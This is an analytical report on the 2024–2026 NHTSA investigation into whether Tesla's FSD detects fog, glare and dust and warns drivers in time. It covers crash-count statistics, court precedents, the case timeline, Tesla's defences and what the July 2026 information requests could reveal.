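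Brand names are a particular problem when comparing driving systems. A classifier trained mostly on Tesla complaints may learn to rely on the term "FSD" and miss a complaint from a BlueCruise owner who writes only that the car was driving hands-free. Masking product names, as the recall researchers masked component names, would reduce this bias. But no classifier can search the narratives Tesla redacts from the public crash data.

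### What four or nine crashes imply about a rate

Even a perfect count is partly a matter of luck. If the conditions that produced four crashes recurred, the next period might bring two or seven. Statisticians often model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If $\mu$ is the long-run average, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

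The exact 95% interval for $\mu$ runs from the value at which a count as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance to the value at which a count as low would have a 2.5% chance. For an observed count $n$, the limits are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025,\;2n} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975,\;2n+2}$$

where $\chi^2_{p,k}$ is the point below which a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $p$. For four crashes the interval is 1.1 to 10.2, and for nine it is 4.1 to 17.1.

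These intervals account only for chance, not for unreported crashes. They also assume that the crashes were independent, which would be wrong if a single dust storm caused three of them. The interval for the first four crashes is probably also a little too high. ODI opened the case because four similar reports had accumulated, and a count high enough to attract attention tends to exceed the long-run average.

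The rise from four to nine is not evidence that FSD was getting worse, because the nine include the original four, cover a longer period and come from a more deliberate search.

A crash rate requires exposure, the amount of driving during which such a crash could have happened, so neither interval is a rate. Four crashes in 4 million miles and four in 4 billion have the same Poisson interval, but the rates differ by a factor of a thousand. The number of vehicles is a poor substitute for mileage. The first four crashes ODI identified came from an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, or about 1.7 per million, but some owners may use FSD on every commute and others hardly ever.

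The same problem affects comparisons between manufacturers. Companies reported more than 2,400 crashes involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and November 2023, most of them in Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's share more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. That is plausible, and the data Tesla's cars transmit probably add to the count too, but the reports alone can't show whether fleet size matters more than risk per mile.

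### Exposure in fog and glare

A crash rate based on total mileage is misleading when the hazard exists only in certain conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that FSD had nine subject crashes in 3 billion miles, or three per billion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national figure of about 6.7 million police-reported crashes in 3.2 trillion miles, or roughly 2,100 per billion. FSD would appear to have almost no problem, but this compares one rare kind of crash with all crashes. It also counts billions of clear-weather miles on which a reduced-visibility crash could not have happened.

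The result changes completely when the calculation uses only the relevant miles:

| Share of miles in reduced visibility | Relevant miles | Crashes per million relevant miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 3 | 1.4 to 5.7 |

The upper end of each interval is about four times the lower end, but the two exposure assumptions give rates that differ tenfold. Better mileage data could therefore reduce the uncertainty more than data on several more crashes would.

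NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, including FSD and manual driving, but not for miles driven in fog or glare. Investigators could estimate these by matching trips with weather records and the position of the sun, though a weather station may be far from a patch of fog. Tesla's records of when FSD detected reduced visibility would be easier to use, but they would leave out the miles on which detection failed, which are the ones under investigation.

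Drivers also skew the comparison if they switch FSD off when fog gets thick. The most dangerous miles then count as manual driving, so FSD will appear safer than it would if both were compared on the same road in the same fog.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Without mileage, investigators can still compare the mix of reports. Drug regulators use the proportional reporting ratio for this purpose, because they often have reports of side effects but don't know how many people took the drug. Suppose $a$ of a system's $n_1$ crash reports mention reduced visibility, and $c$ of the $n_2$ reports for comparable systems do. The ratio is

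$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/n_1}{c/n_2}$$

In an invented case, 12 of 200 reports for one system mention reduced visibility, against 6 of 400 for its peers. The shares are 6% and 1.5%, which gives a ratio of 4. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Several others don't require a defect:

- The system's owners may live in foggier places. Suppose all 18 reduced-visibility reports came from one foggy region, which produced 150 of the system's reports and 75 of its peers'. The share within the region would be 8% for both, and the ratio would be 1.
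- Its owners may use it mainly for commuting, when the sun is more often low.
- Its manufacturer may have video of each crash and mention glare where a competitor would report only clear weather and daylight.
- Drivers of the other systems may switch them off in fog, or the systems may switch themselves off, so that fewer of their foggy crashes appear in the reports.

The ratio can also rise because a system is better at avoiding other kinds of crashes. If the invented system avoided half of its 188 other crashes, 12 of its 106 remaining reports would mention reduced visibility, and the ratio would rise to 7.5 although the system was no worse in fog. Conversely, a system that crashed twice as often as its peers in every condition would have a ratio of 1. Investigators can account for climate and time of day by comparing reports from the same region and hour, but 12 cases soon become too few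 to compare.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched 2,703 Standing General Order records from 2021 to July 2024 for patterns, using K-means clustering, which groups similar crashes, and association rule mining, which looks for details that occur together unusually often. A common measure in rule mining is lift, the number of times two details occur together divided by the number expected if they were unrelated. In the invented case, 12 reports involve both the system and reduced visibility, compared with an expected 6, so the lift is 2.

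Lift is open to the same alternative explanations as the reporting ratio because it doesn't use exposure either. Duplicates can also distort it. The researchers combined and simplified the data fields, but this step removed no repeat reports of the same crash, since there were 2,703 rows both before and after. There are also no correct answers to score the clusters against. A pattern found this way is worth following up, but it needs confirmation in later reports or vehicle data before it counts as evidence of a defect.

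### How many crashes are enough

The FSD case involves nine crashes in 3.2 million vehicles, or fewer than three per million, and people also crash in fog. Both are obvious objections. US courts have not required a high failure rate, but they have required evidence that the vehicle was at fault.

The decision that defined a defect by a "significant number of failures" concerned pickup truck wheels that broke. Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, explained that the failures need not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. Whether their number is significant depends on factors such as the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. The government also didn't have to identify an engineering cause. It had statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, or roughly one for every 1,900 wheels GM installed,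 and the court considered that number clearly significant. The court still sent the case back for trial because GM might show that owners had grossly overloaded their trucks.

Two years later, the same court considered a carburettor fault that had caused at least 665 reported engine fires. GM predicted between zero and three more injuries. Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that even an "exceedingly small" number was unreasonable for such a dangerous fault. He noted that the court had recently ruled against GM over a steering part for which an expert predicted only two future injuries. In both cases, however, GM had conceded that the part was defective, so the decisions concern how much harm a known defect must threaten. They don't show that a few crashes can prove a defect.

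A later case over the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars is more like the FSD investigation. NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels locked too early and made the cars spin. It lost, despite having more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, Starr (1988) reasoned that cars skid for many reasons, including worn tires and steering errors, and that drivers can't reliably tell which one caused a skid. Of the reported skids, 82.5% had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars without finding a physical cause or reproducing the incidents.

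Comparing complaint rates did not prove the government's case, because publicity had inflated the number of complaints. NHTSA had released film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw on television. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still at issue, a rate similar to that of other cars NHTSA had investigated and cleared. Publicity about FSD could also inflate owner complaints, though it should have less effect on reports of crashes that Tesla must report.

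One of the government's arguments matters for reduced visibility. GM had shown that X-cars had fewer accidents overall than several competitors, and the government replied that a rare fault would not show up in statistics dominated by driver error. Starr called the government's arguments on this point "substantial" but did not resolve them. He also declined to rule that complaints alone could never prove a defect.

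A crash in fog can happen without any fault in the vehicle, so it is important to know whether the crashes share a mechanism. In a guidance bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) argued that if the cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even if no vehicle has yet failed. It also gave low frequency less weight when the hazard is substantial. The bulletin has no legal force, and a manufacturer could challenge it in court, but its reasoning suits software well. Cars with the same software version and cameras share the same weaknesses, so if ODI could reliably reproduce a missing warning in a test, the number of crashes would matter much less.

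However, crashes without a warning don't by themselves show that the detector is poor. Suppose FSD encountered reduced visibility a million times and warned the driver in 95% of cases. If one in 100,000 warned drivers crashed, and one in 1,000 unwarned drivers did, there would be about 10 crashes with a warning and 50 without. Investigators who looked only at crashes would find no warning in about five out of six, even though the detector worked 19 times out of 20.

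The law does not require a perfect detector, so ODI also needs to know how often FSD fails to detect reduced visibility when no crash follows. It has asked Tesla for the detector's counts of true and false positives and negatives. ODI could use these to estimate that rate if Tesla's test data resemble its customers' driving conditions.

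## The Tesla reduced-visibility investigation from 2024 to 2026

The investigation concerns a warning function that Tesla introduced when it stopped using radar. In mid-2021, the company began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the function, a degradation detection system, during the change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation on Twitter: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR, so radar was turned off." SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so Musk was claiming that radar by then added more noise than information.

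NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can no longer perceive the road properly and fails to warn the driver, an allegation ODI took 17 months to reach. NHTSA does not allege that removing radar was itself a defect.

### The fatal crash and the preliminary evaluation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash under the Standing General Order 212 days later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

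The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update. NHTSA mentions updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes but doesn't link this one to the crash. The 212-day gap is not necessarily a violation, because the deadline for reporting was counted from the date Tesla received notice, and the case documents don't give that date.

ODI opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and four crashes, one involving a Model Y and three involving Model 3s. One of the Model 3 crashes caused a reported injury. NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the software.

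NHTSA sent its first information request, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), on 5 November. Tesla sent an initial response on the due date, 18 December, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. These parts included Tesla's assessment of a field incident and its internal analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla argued that competitors could use this material to improve their technology, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand.

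Tesla's answer to a July 2025 follow-up email has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The public therefore knows Tesla's evidence mostly through NHTSA's short summaries. The confidentiality may hurt Tesla as well as protect it, because any test results in its favour are also withheld.

In May 2025, NHTSA also asked Tesla about the robotaxi service the company was about to launch in Austin, Texas. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that the agency wanted to assess how the system would react to reduced visibility. A driverless robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it would have to handle fog or glare by itself. The investigation's formal scope never expanded to include driverless vehicles. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA still defined the system under investigation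 as FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), both of which need a driver.

### How the allegation narrowed

On 18 March 2026, ODI closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had changed its description of the alleged defect twice.

| Date | Alleged defect | Crashes | Estimated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | FSD's engineering controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | 4 | 2,410,002 |
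| 5 November 2024 | FSD does not fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it | 4 | No new estimate |
| 18 March 2026 | FSD's degradation detection system does not detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately | 9 | 3,203,754 |

Suppose a car recognises fog, warns the driver ten seconds before reaching a stopped truck, and continues at 70 mph. The October 2024 wording could cover this case because the car arguably should have slowed down, but the March 2026 wording probably would not, because the driver received a timely warning.

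The narrower allegation is easier to prove because ODI can concentrate on whether the driver received a usable warning. It doesn't have to establish how well a camera must see through fog, which no federal standard defines. The allegation also suits a Level 2 system, where the driver is supposed to take over. But Tesla might resolve it with an earlier or louder alert, even if FSD still drove too fast for what its cameras could see.

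ODI's concern about drivers changed in a similar way. In November 2024, NHTSA wrote that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. By July 2026, it was concerned that drivers might not have known that FSD had encountered conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. The later concern applies even to drivers who choose sensibly at the start of a trip, because the cameras can stop working properly along the way.

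NHTSA also changed which crashes count. The 2024 letter included crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and the 2026 letter shortened this to 15 seconds. This could exclude some crashes in which the driver took over early. But the 2026 letter also allows a post-crash assessment to establish that visibility was reduced, which could add others. NHTSA still counted nine crashes after both changes.

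### The nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles

The estimated number of vehicles rose by about a third between the two investigations, partly because the second includes 2025 and 2026 models. The estimate covers cars that have FSD, whether or not they have failed to warn a driver. Under the July 2026 definition, a car counts if FSD has ever been active on it in the United States, even if the owner tried it only once.

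The investigation grew from four crashes to nine. NHTSA lists the manufacturer as the source for two of them and Standing General Order or media reports as the source for the other seven, so Tesla apparently supplied the two that have no report number under the Order. None came from an owner's complaint, and NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) confirms that no complaints were attached to the case when the engineering analysis opened.

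NHTSA may already have had the report on at least one of the five when it opened the investigation. That report's number, 13781-7964, is lower than 13781-8004, the number of one of the original four, so it was filed earlier if the numbers follow the order of filing. NHTSA may have recognised its relevance only later because the standard fields on a crash report often don't record glare.

The five added crashes were probably less severe than the first four. NHTSA lists one death and one injured person in both its 2024 and 2026 summaries. The 2026 summary lists two "injury incidents", up from one, probably because it counts the fatal crash as one of them. If so, none of the added crashes caused a reported injury.

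### What ODI has found

ODI's main finding is that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before impact, or both. NHTSA gives no breakdown, so it isn't clear how many drivers received no alert and how many received one too late. It also doesn't define "immediately". Even a two-second warning would be too short for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking.

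The distinction affects how Tesla could fix the problem. A detector that misses glare entirely may need new training data or a different method. One that detects glare a few seconds late might need only a lower threshold, although this would produce more false alarms.

ODI also found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This finding probably applies only to the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, because NHTSA states it directly after describing them. Some readers have applied it to all nine crashes, but the fatal crash involved a pedestrian, and NHTSA doesn't mention a vehicle ahead in that case.

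The vehicles that FSD lost track of are important evidence because they connect poor visibility to a dangerous error. In these crashes, FSD was approaching a vehicle it was not tracking, so the driver needed to intervene but received no alert in time to do so. A missing alert about glare would have done little harm if FSD had continued to track every car ahead.

Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" is weaker than "prevented", since an alert half a second earlier could affect a crash without avoiding it. Tesla's method is not public, but a company has little reason to understate how well its own fix works, so the six crashes that the update apparently would not have affected are stronger evidence about the fix than the other three.

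According to NHTSA's July 2026 letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in a 2024 update and removed its chime. This may have made the alert easier to miss for a driver looking at the road or a phone. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as reducing false alarms that drivers were learning to ignore. NHTSA has asked for the reason but has not published an answer, and it has not connected the change to any of the nine crashes.

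### What ODI suspects

ODI has written that the crashes "raise concerns" that the detector fails in glare and airborne obscurants, both before and after the update. It has not found that FSD has a safety defect.

The evidence is stronger for the original version of the detector than for the updated one. When ODI opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The only figure ODI has published on the updated detector is Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine, which describes how the update might have performed in crashes that had already happened.

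NHTSA lists the report numbers of six more recent incidents that it calls "potentially related", but has not added them to the nine. If some of the cars had the updated detector and still gave no timely warning, those crashes would be evidence of how the update performs on the road, which Tesla's analysis of older crashes cannot show. NHTSA has not published which software the cars were running.

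ODI also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes during parts of the period, because Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. ODI has not accused Tesla of hiding crashes or estimated how many may be missing.

In response to the first information request, Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which could show what the company knew about the limits of cameras. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of camera-only perception and to changes in the degradation detection system, and has asked for all related messages, tests and reports. Electrek (2026) described this as the most striking request in the letter.

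The document is not public, so it is unclear whether its title is an admission that radar was preventing crashes, is ironic, or refers to a narrow test. If the document shows that Tesla's engineers knew cameras alone would miss vehicles in glare or fog, it would help ODI argue that Tesla could foresee the danger, but it would not by itself show that the warning system failed.

### Tesla's position

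Tesla's main argument is that the driver is responsible. In April 2024, it briefed ODI on a free trial of FSD and the renaming of FSD Beta to FSD (Supervised). It pointed to its owner's manual, on-screen messages and a YouTube video, which all tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control.

This argument has some force in reduced visibility. A driver can't see a crack inside a steering column, but can usually see fog and can often tell when the sun is low enough to saturate a camera. Tesla could reasonably say that drivers don't need an alert about conditions they can already see. However, a driver who sees fog may not know that FSD has stopped detecting the car ahead, particularly if FSD handled the last three patches of fog without trouble.

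Tesla's publicity also weakens the argument. In a May 2024 email, which NHTSA later attached to its first information request, ODI division chief Gregory Magno told Tesla that its social media posts conflicted with its instructions to drivers. The YouTube video about supervision had about 212,500 views. A Tesla post that said FSD can reduce fatigue and shared a video of a driver with hands mostly off the wheel had 50.3 million. That is more than 200 times as many, though the two sites may count views differently.

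Some later statements concern visibility directly. When a post said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also claimed that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA listed both statements among 15 examples and asked Tesla whether they are accurate and whether they imply more capability than FSD has. Foreseeable misuse can count towards a defect, and Tesla can hardly call a driver's trust in FSD in fog unforeseeable after Musk told the public that it works in all conditions.

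Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. That is doubtful where glare saturates the pixels, and even if true, it doesn't deal with fog or dust. More than a year after the call, NHTSA was still asking which cars had the capability and whether it would have helped in each crash, so the claim cannot yet be tested against the evidence in the case.

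Tesla's broadest defence is statistical. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), an article on a site that covers Tesla, summarises the company's data for North America. Tesla defines a major collision as one in which an airbag deploys.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) engaged | About 5.1 to 5.7 million |
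| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | About 2.1 million |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | About 699,000 |

Tesla often compares the first figure with the last, which makes FSD look at least seven times safer. But the US average includes older cars without automatic emergency braking, and critics say it mixes different definitions of a crash. Comparing Teslas with Teslas is fairer and reduces the advantage to about 2.4 to 2.7 times. According to Tesla figures reported by Teslarati, cars using FSD in five European countries had 4.1 times fewer collisions over more than 100 million km than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

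An advantage of this size would be impressive if it held up on the same roads under the same conditions. It would still reflect the combined performance of FSD and its driver, because FSD's record improves whenever a driver intervenes in fog and avoids a crash.

The statistics are also of little use for judging how FSD performs in reduced visibility. Suppose FSD had covered 3 billion miles with one major collision every 5.4 million miles, or about 556 collisions. If these included all nine subject crashes, removing them would raise the average distance between collisions only to about 5.5 million miles. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving overall and still have a serious problem in glare or fog. To rule that out, Tesla would need to compare crash rates in those conditions, which the figures Teslarati reports don't separate out.

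### The July 2026 request and the present state of the case

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, on subjects from the detector's error counts to the activities drivers may safely do while using FSD. The answers were due on 12 August. On 5 August, the last day it could request an extension, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them. It gave much the same reason for each, that it needed the time to find and compile the material. ODI agreed the next day, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September.

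The eight requests cover much of the most important evidence. They concern "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting, Tesla's tests, its software changes, its alert design and the details of each subject crash. Tesla still had to provide its mileage data, its reasons for removing the chime and the detector's error counts by the original date.

By early December 2026, NHTSA had not asked Tesla to recall the vehicles, announced a recall by Tesla in this case, or closed the investigation. Public versions of Tesla's answers may reveal little, because Tesla marked much of its earlier material as confidential.

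Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discusses the engineering analysis in its coverage of a crash on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed-off crash scene in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The crash would belong in this investigation only if FSD was engaged and visibility was reduced, and investigators had not confirmed either when the article appeared.

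Under ODI's old one-year goal, this engineering analysis would end in March 2027. At the average pace auditors found for cases from 2018 and 2019, it would continue until December 2028.

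## What an engineering analysis measures in a perception system

ODI opened the engineering analysis to assess whether FSD can detect degraded perception and, in NHTSA's words, "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". NHTSA hasn't said how many seconds would be sufficient. The 24 requests in its July 2026 letter to Tesla cover most of what an investigator would need to work that out: how far the cameras can see in fog, how quickly the software detects when they can't see far enough, what the driver then sees and hears, and how long drivers take to react. Together, the requests amount to a test plan that relies mostly on Tesla's own records.

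### The distance a warned driver needs

A car at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ in the time $t$ before it starts to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate $a$, it needs another $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the total is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) needs about 160 m to stop if it brakes firmly at 6 m/s² and it takes 2.5 seconds in total for the software to detect a problem, the alert to appear and the driver to respond. The car covers 78 m before braking and 82 m while braking.

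If fog hides a stopped truck until it is 100 m away, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time comes from solving the same equation for $v$:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

The answer is about 22.7 m/s, or 51 mph. A car that was still doing 70 mph when the truck appeared would brake for only the last 22 m and hit the truck at about 60 mph.

| Time before braking starts | Distance needed at 70 mph | Highest safe speed with 100 m of visibility |
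|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 129 m | 60 mph |
| 2.5 s | 160 m | 51 mph |
| 4 s | 207 m | 41 mph |
| 6 s | 269 m | 31 mph |

On a damp road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the 160 m increases to about 201 m, the same increase that another 1.3 seconds of delay would cause.

These figures measure time from when the truck comes into view, but a visibility alert can come earlier because a driver can respond to fog before seeing an obstacle. A driver who gets the alert at the edge of a fog bank can slow to 51 mph, which leaves room to stop. If the alert comes after the truck appears, the driver has to divide attention between the two in the last two or three seconds.

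### Whether 2.5 seconds is realistic

The allowance is probably too short. US highway engineers commonly allow 2.5 seconds just for a driver to notice a hazard and begin braking, and they assume the person is already driving. If a supervising driver needs the same 2.5 seconds and the software takes one second to recognise glare and show an alert, the total is 3.5 seconds and the car needs 191 m to stop.

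Simulator experiments often find average takeover times of two to three seconds after an urgent alert, but many drivers are slower than the average. People in a simulator also usually expect something to happen, while owners who have made the same commute with FSD for months may not. Digital Trends describes this as automation complacency, in which drivers find it harder to stay alert the more smoothly a system handles routine driving.

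NHTSA asked Tesla for its research on how quickly FSD drivers react, including how it recruited participants. Recruitment matters because testing engineers who know the system's weak points would show little about ordinary owners. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every acceptable hand position and activity, and to assess how each affects a driver's ability to intervene in reduced visibility.

Tesla may find that list difficult to write. When an owner asked whether texting was allowed, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and sitting with legs crossed away from the pedals. That driver would need to put down the cup, find the brake and work out what is wrong, so the four-second and six-second rows of the table are more realistic than the 2.5-second one.

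Drowsy drivers react more slowly. In a partly redacted email to Tesla, ODI's director, Topka (2025), raised the concern that a new function would encourage drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers to use FSD. She asked how Tesla reconciled this with its manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

If Tesla's own research shows that ordinary owners need four seconds to respond and FSD typically gives them two, ODI will have good evidence of a defect, regardless of the manual's instructions. Tesla's claim that supervision works would be much more convincing if owners in realistic tests, including the slower ones, responded within the time FSD gives them.

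### How far the cameras can see

NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Detection means registering that something is there, while classification means recognising it as, for example, a truck. Classification usually needs more detail, so it tends to happen closer to the object.

Suppose that in a certain fog FSD detects a stopped truck at 140 m and classifies it at 100 m. If FSD brakes only for objects it has classified, and starts braking within half a second, it needs about 97 m to stop and just avoids the truck. A driver first alerted at 100 m would react too slowly to stop in time, so the same classification distance can be adequate for automatic braking but inadequate for a warning.

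The figures would support a defect finding if they showed that, in ordinary fog or glare, the car's range for recognising a stopped vehicle falls below its stopping distance, yet the car continues at full speed without an alert. They would weigh against that finding if FSD always slows down or alerts the driver before the range gets that short.

The distance at which FSD detects 95% of stopped vehicles would be a more useful measure than its maximum detection distance. If FSD detected one truck in ten at 200 m and nine in ten only at 80 m, Tesla could truthfully report a maximum of 200 m. NHTSA's list includes smoke but leaves out airborne dust, one of the conditions that prompted the investigation.

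If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data. If it has neither, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions. An answer without data would make Musk's claim that FSD works in all conditions hard to defend, though it wouldn't prove a defect.

NHTSA also asked what each sensor contributed in every version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 to 2026, and how accurately the system measures relative speed. Tesla removed radar during this period, so the answers could show what capability the system lost as a result. Radar measures relative speed directly, while camera software has to infer it from a series of images.

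### From fog in view to disengagement

For each condition in which FSD disengages, NHTSA asked Tesla for four time intervals:

- from the moment the obscuring condition comes into view until FSD recognises it
- from recognition until FSD decides whether to stay engaged
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until FSD disengages

The first interval matters most, and a manufacturer could easily leave it out. Suppose a car is traveling at 70 mph when a fog bank comes into view 250 m ahead, eight seconds away. The table compares two invented systems.

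| Event | Early recognition | Late recognition |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises the fog | 3 s, 156 m before the fog | 9 s, 32 m inside it |
| Driver gets an alert | 3.5 s, 140 m before the fog | 9.5 s, 47 m inside it |
| System disengages | 8 s, at the edge of the fog | 10 s, 63 m inside it |

Both systems alert the driver half a second after they recognise the fog, so that delay does not distinguish them. The first system's alert comes 4.5 seconds before the fog begins, which gives the driver enough time to respond and slow to 51 mph. The second system's alert comes half a second before disengagement, when the car is already deep in the fog.

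Long delays before recognition, or disengagement before most drivers could respond, would support the allegation. A short gap between alert and disengagement would be less serious if the car had already begun to slow down. NHTSA asked separately about any braking or steering at or before disengagement.

NHTSA also asked Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. If Tesla lists low sun or dust, it concedes much of the allegation, because FSD cannot warn a driver about a condition it doesn't recognise. If Tesla lists no conditions, it will have to explain why its own analysis found that the updated detector might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

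### The colour and sound of the alert

An alert helps only if the driver notices it. NHTSA asked Tesla for the colour, font size, loudness, location and duration of every alert about driver readiness in reduced visibility, and for the confidence threshold that triggers it. It also asked whether the driver can turn the alert off or swipe it away, and which human factors research Tesla had used in the design.

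In 2024, for example, the "FSD Degraded" alert changed from red to yellow and lost its chime. Drivers can hear a chime wherever they are looking, but they have to look at the screen to see a message. A driver who glances at the screen once every eight seconds would take four seconds on average to notice a silent alert. At 70 mph, the car travels 125 m in that time, and the 2.5-second allowance runs out before the driver knows there is a problem.

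The alert's colour is harder to judge. Red on a dashboard usually means the driver should act at once, and yellow means caution. Yellow may be right when slight glare affects one camera and FSD is still tracking the traffic, but not if FSD has lost track of the car ahead. The choice depends largely on how degraded the system must be before the alert appears, and on whether a separate, louder alarm follows if the degradation gets worse.

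Tesla could defend the change with evidence that drivers had been ignoring the chime and responded at least as well to the new version. If Tesla removed the chime without testing drivers, or tested them and found that they responded more slowly, the change would support a finding of a defect. The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

For each subject crash, NHTSA also asked about degradation alerts that the driver could not see or hear. If a car recorded such an alert six seconds before impact and showed the driver nothing, the failure was in its warning, since it had detected the degradation.

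### What the detectors learned and how often they fail

NHTSA named two pieces of Tesla software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, and requested the same information about each. The names suggest an older and a newer detector of degraded vision. The Ranker may be the update that Tesla began developing in June 2024, but NHTSA hasn't confirmed this.

The requests cover the size of the training, validation and test datasets, how many examples in each show fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. However, NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break those outcome counts down by condition. An invented test set of 1,000 degraded images shows what a single total can hide:

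| Condition | Images | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Fog | 280 | 266 | 95% |
| Dust | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

The detector finds 95% of degraded images but misses three-quarters of those with dust. Investigators could suspect this weakness from the small number of dust images, only 20, but they would need the detection rate for each type of degradation to confirm it.

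NHTSA also asked for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the detector. Ten are enough to reveal careless labelling, since the chance of seeing at least one mistake would be about 89% if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The examples can't show what the detector misses, because they all come from conditions that trigger it.

NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had adjusted the detectors' thresholds because of photon-counting, the camera capability that Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare. If the new processing changes how images look, the update would cause a distribution shift in the warning system. The same glare may then produce a different score, and a threshold that worked before the update may be too high or too low.

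If Tesla knew that its detector was poor at recognising glare or dust and released it without another safeguard, that would be strong evidence of a defect. The best evidence against a defect would be high detection rates in each condition, measured on images like those the cars record at dawn, at dusk and on dusty roads. A fairly high miss rate might still be tolerable if most misses occurred in mild haze, where FSD could still track every vehicle.

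### Fewer false slowdowns, more missed conditions

Tesla has good reason to limit false detections, because a car that brakes on a clear highway when a shadow looks like fog may cause a crash behind it, and drivers soon stop trusting a system that does this. NHTSA asked about every change released since 1 April 2023 to reduce false detections related to reduced visibility and the false braking they cause. It asked for the outcome counts and any loss of correct detections.

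Suppose that, over the same amount of driving, a change to the threshold cuts false slowdowns from 3,000 to 1,000 but raises FSD's misses from 500 to 1,200 in 10,000 encounters with reduced visibility. The change prevents 2,000 false slowdowns and adds 700 misses, so it prevents about 2.9 false slowdowns for each added miss. It reduces total harm only if an average miss is less than 2.9 times as harmful as an average false slowdown. That is possible if most misses occur in light haze on empty roads, but unlikely if many occur in thick fog at 70 mph.

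NHTSA's question about how Tesla made each change therefore matters. Better labels or more training images can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold can't, so a fall in false braking doesn't by itself show that Tesla sacrificed detection.

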